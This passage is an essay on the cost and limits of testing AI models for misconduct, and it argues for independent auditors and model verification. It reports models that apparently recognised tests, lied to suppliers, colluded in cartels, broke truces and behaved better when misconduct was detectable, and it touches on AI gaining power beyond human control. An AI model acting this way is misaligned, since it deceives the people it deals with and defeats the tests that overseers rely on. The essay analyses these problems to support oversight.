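Testing for common violations is cheap. If a system invents a policy in at least one request in 1,000, it has at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test requests without doing so. At $1.10 each, those tests cost $3,300. To rule out with the same confidence a disaster that happens once in a million requests, a tester would need three million tests. Those would cost about $3.3 million, and the tester would have to repeat them for each new version.

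All this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. AI models can also suspect that they are being tested. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. When it turned down unethical offers, it seemed to fear punishment more than it objected to the act. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect the behavior. A model like that would behave well where buyers could detect misconduct, but not necessarily elsewhere.

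Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so it might treat real customers better.

Even an accurate test soon goes out of date. An engineer who measures a factory's column can expect it to be there next year, but an AI model may be replaced within months. Anthropic released four versions of Opus between April and September 2026. Opus 4.7 lied and colluded, and Opus 4.8 mostly stopped lying. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times but still lied to suppliers. A brand's past conduct is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will behave. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, adds that a company selling a model over the internet can change its quality with controls that customers can't see. Maier is writing about quality, but a seller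 could relax a safeguard the same way.

Sellers' own tests don't settle whether a model will behave honestly. According to TechFeed, reports of Opus 5's collusion appeared five days after Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, since a model can be honest in most conversations and still lie when its instructions reward only profit. A buyer who plans to use the model for purchasing needs to know how it behaves under such instructions.

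In some ways, AI is easier to inspect than a factory. If the developer allows it, an auditor can run the same model a million times, vary one detail at a time and read its written reasoning. The results are only useful if the developer serves customers the model that the auditor tested. Garages that test emissions pass more dirty cars when they compete for drivers, so a developer shouldn't be able to choose a lenient auditor. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on every developer.

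Agents that trade with strangers need a way to prove which model they are. In the July Arena games, according to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its games, and its next opponents had no way to know this. Distrust may also hurt unaligned agents, since a cartel partner that breaks truces is as dangerous to other cheats as to honest firms.

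In a contest for long-run influence, verification has to work before the system gains power, because a buyer can cancel a contract with a dishonest supplier but may be unable to take back control from an AI. The most capable systems, which matter most, would also be the most likely to recognize a test, so good behavior in testing would be the weakest evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.
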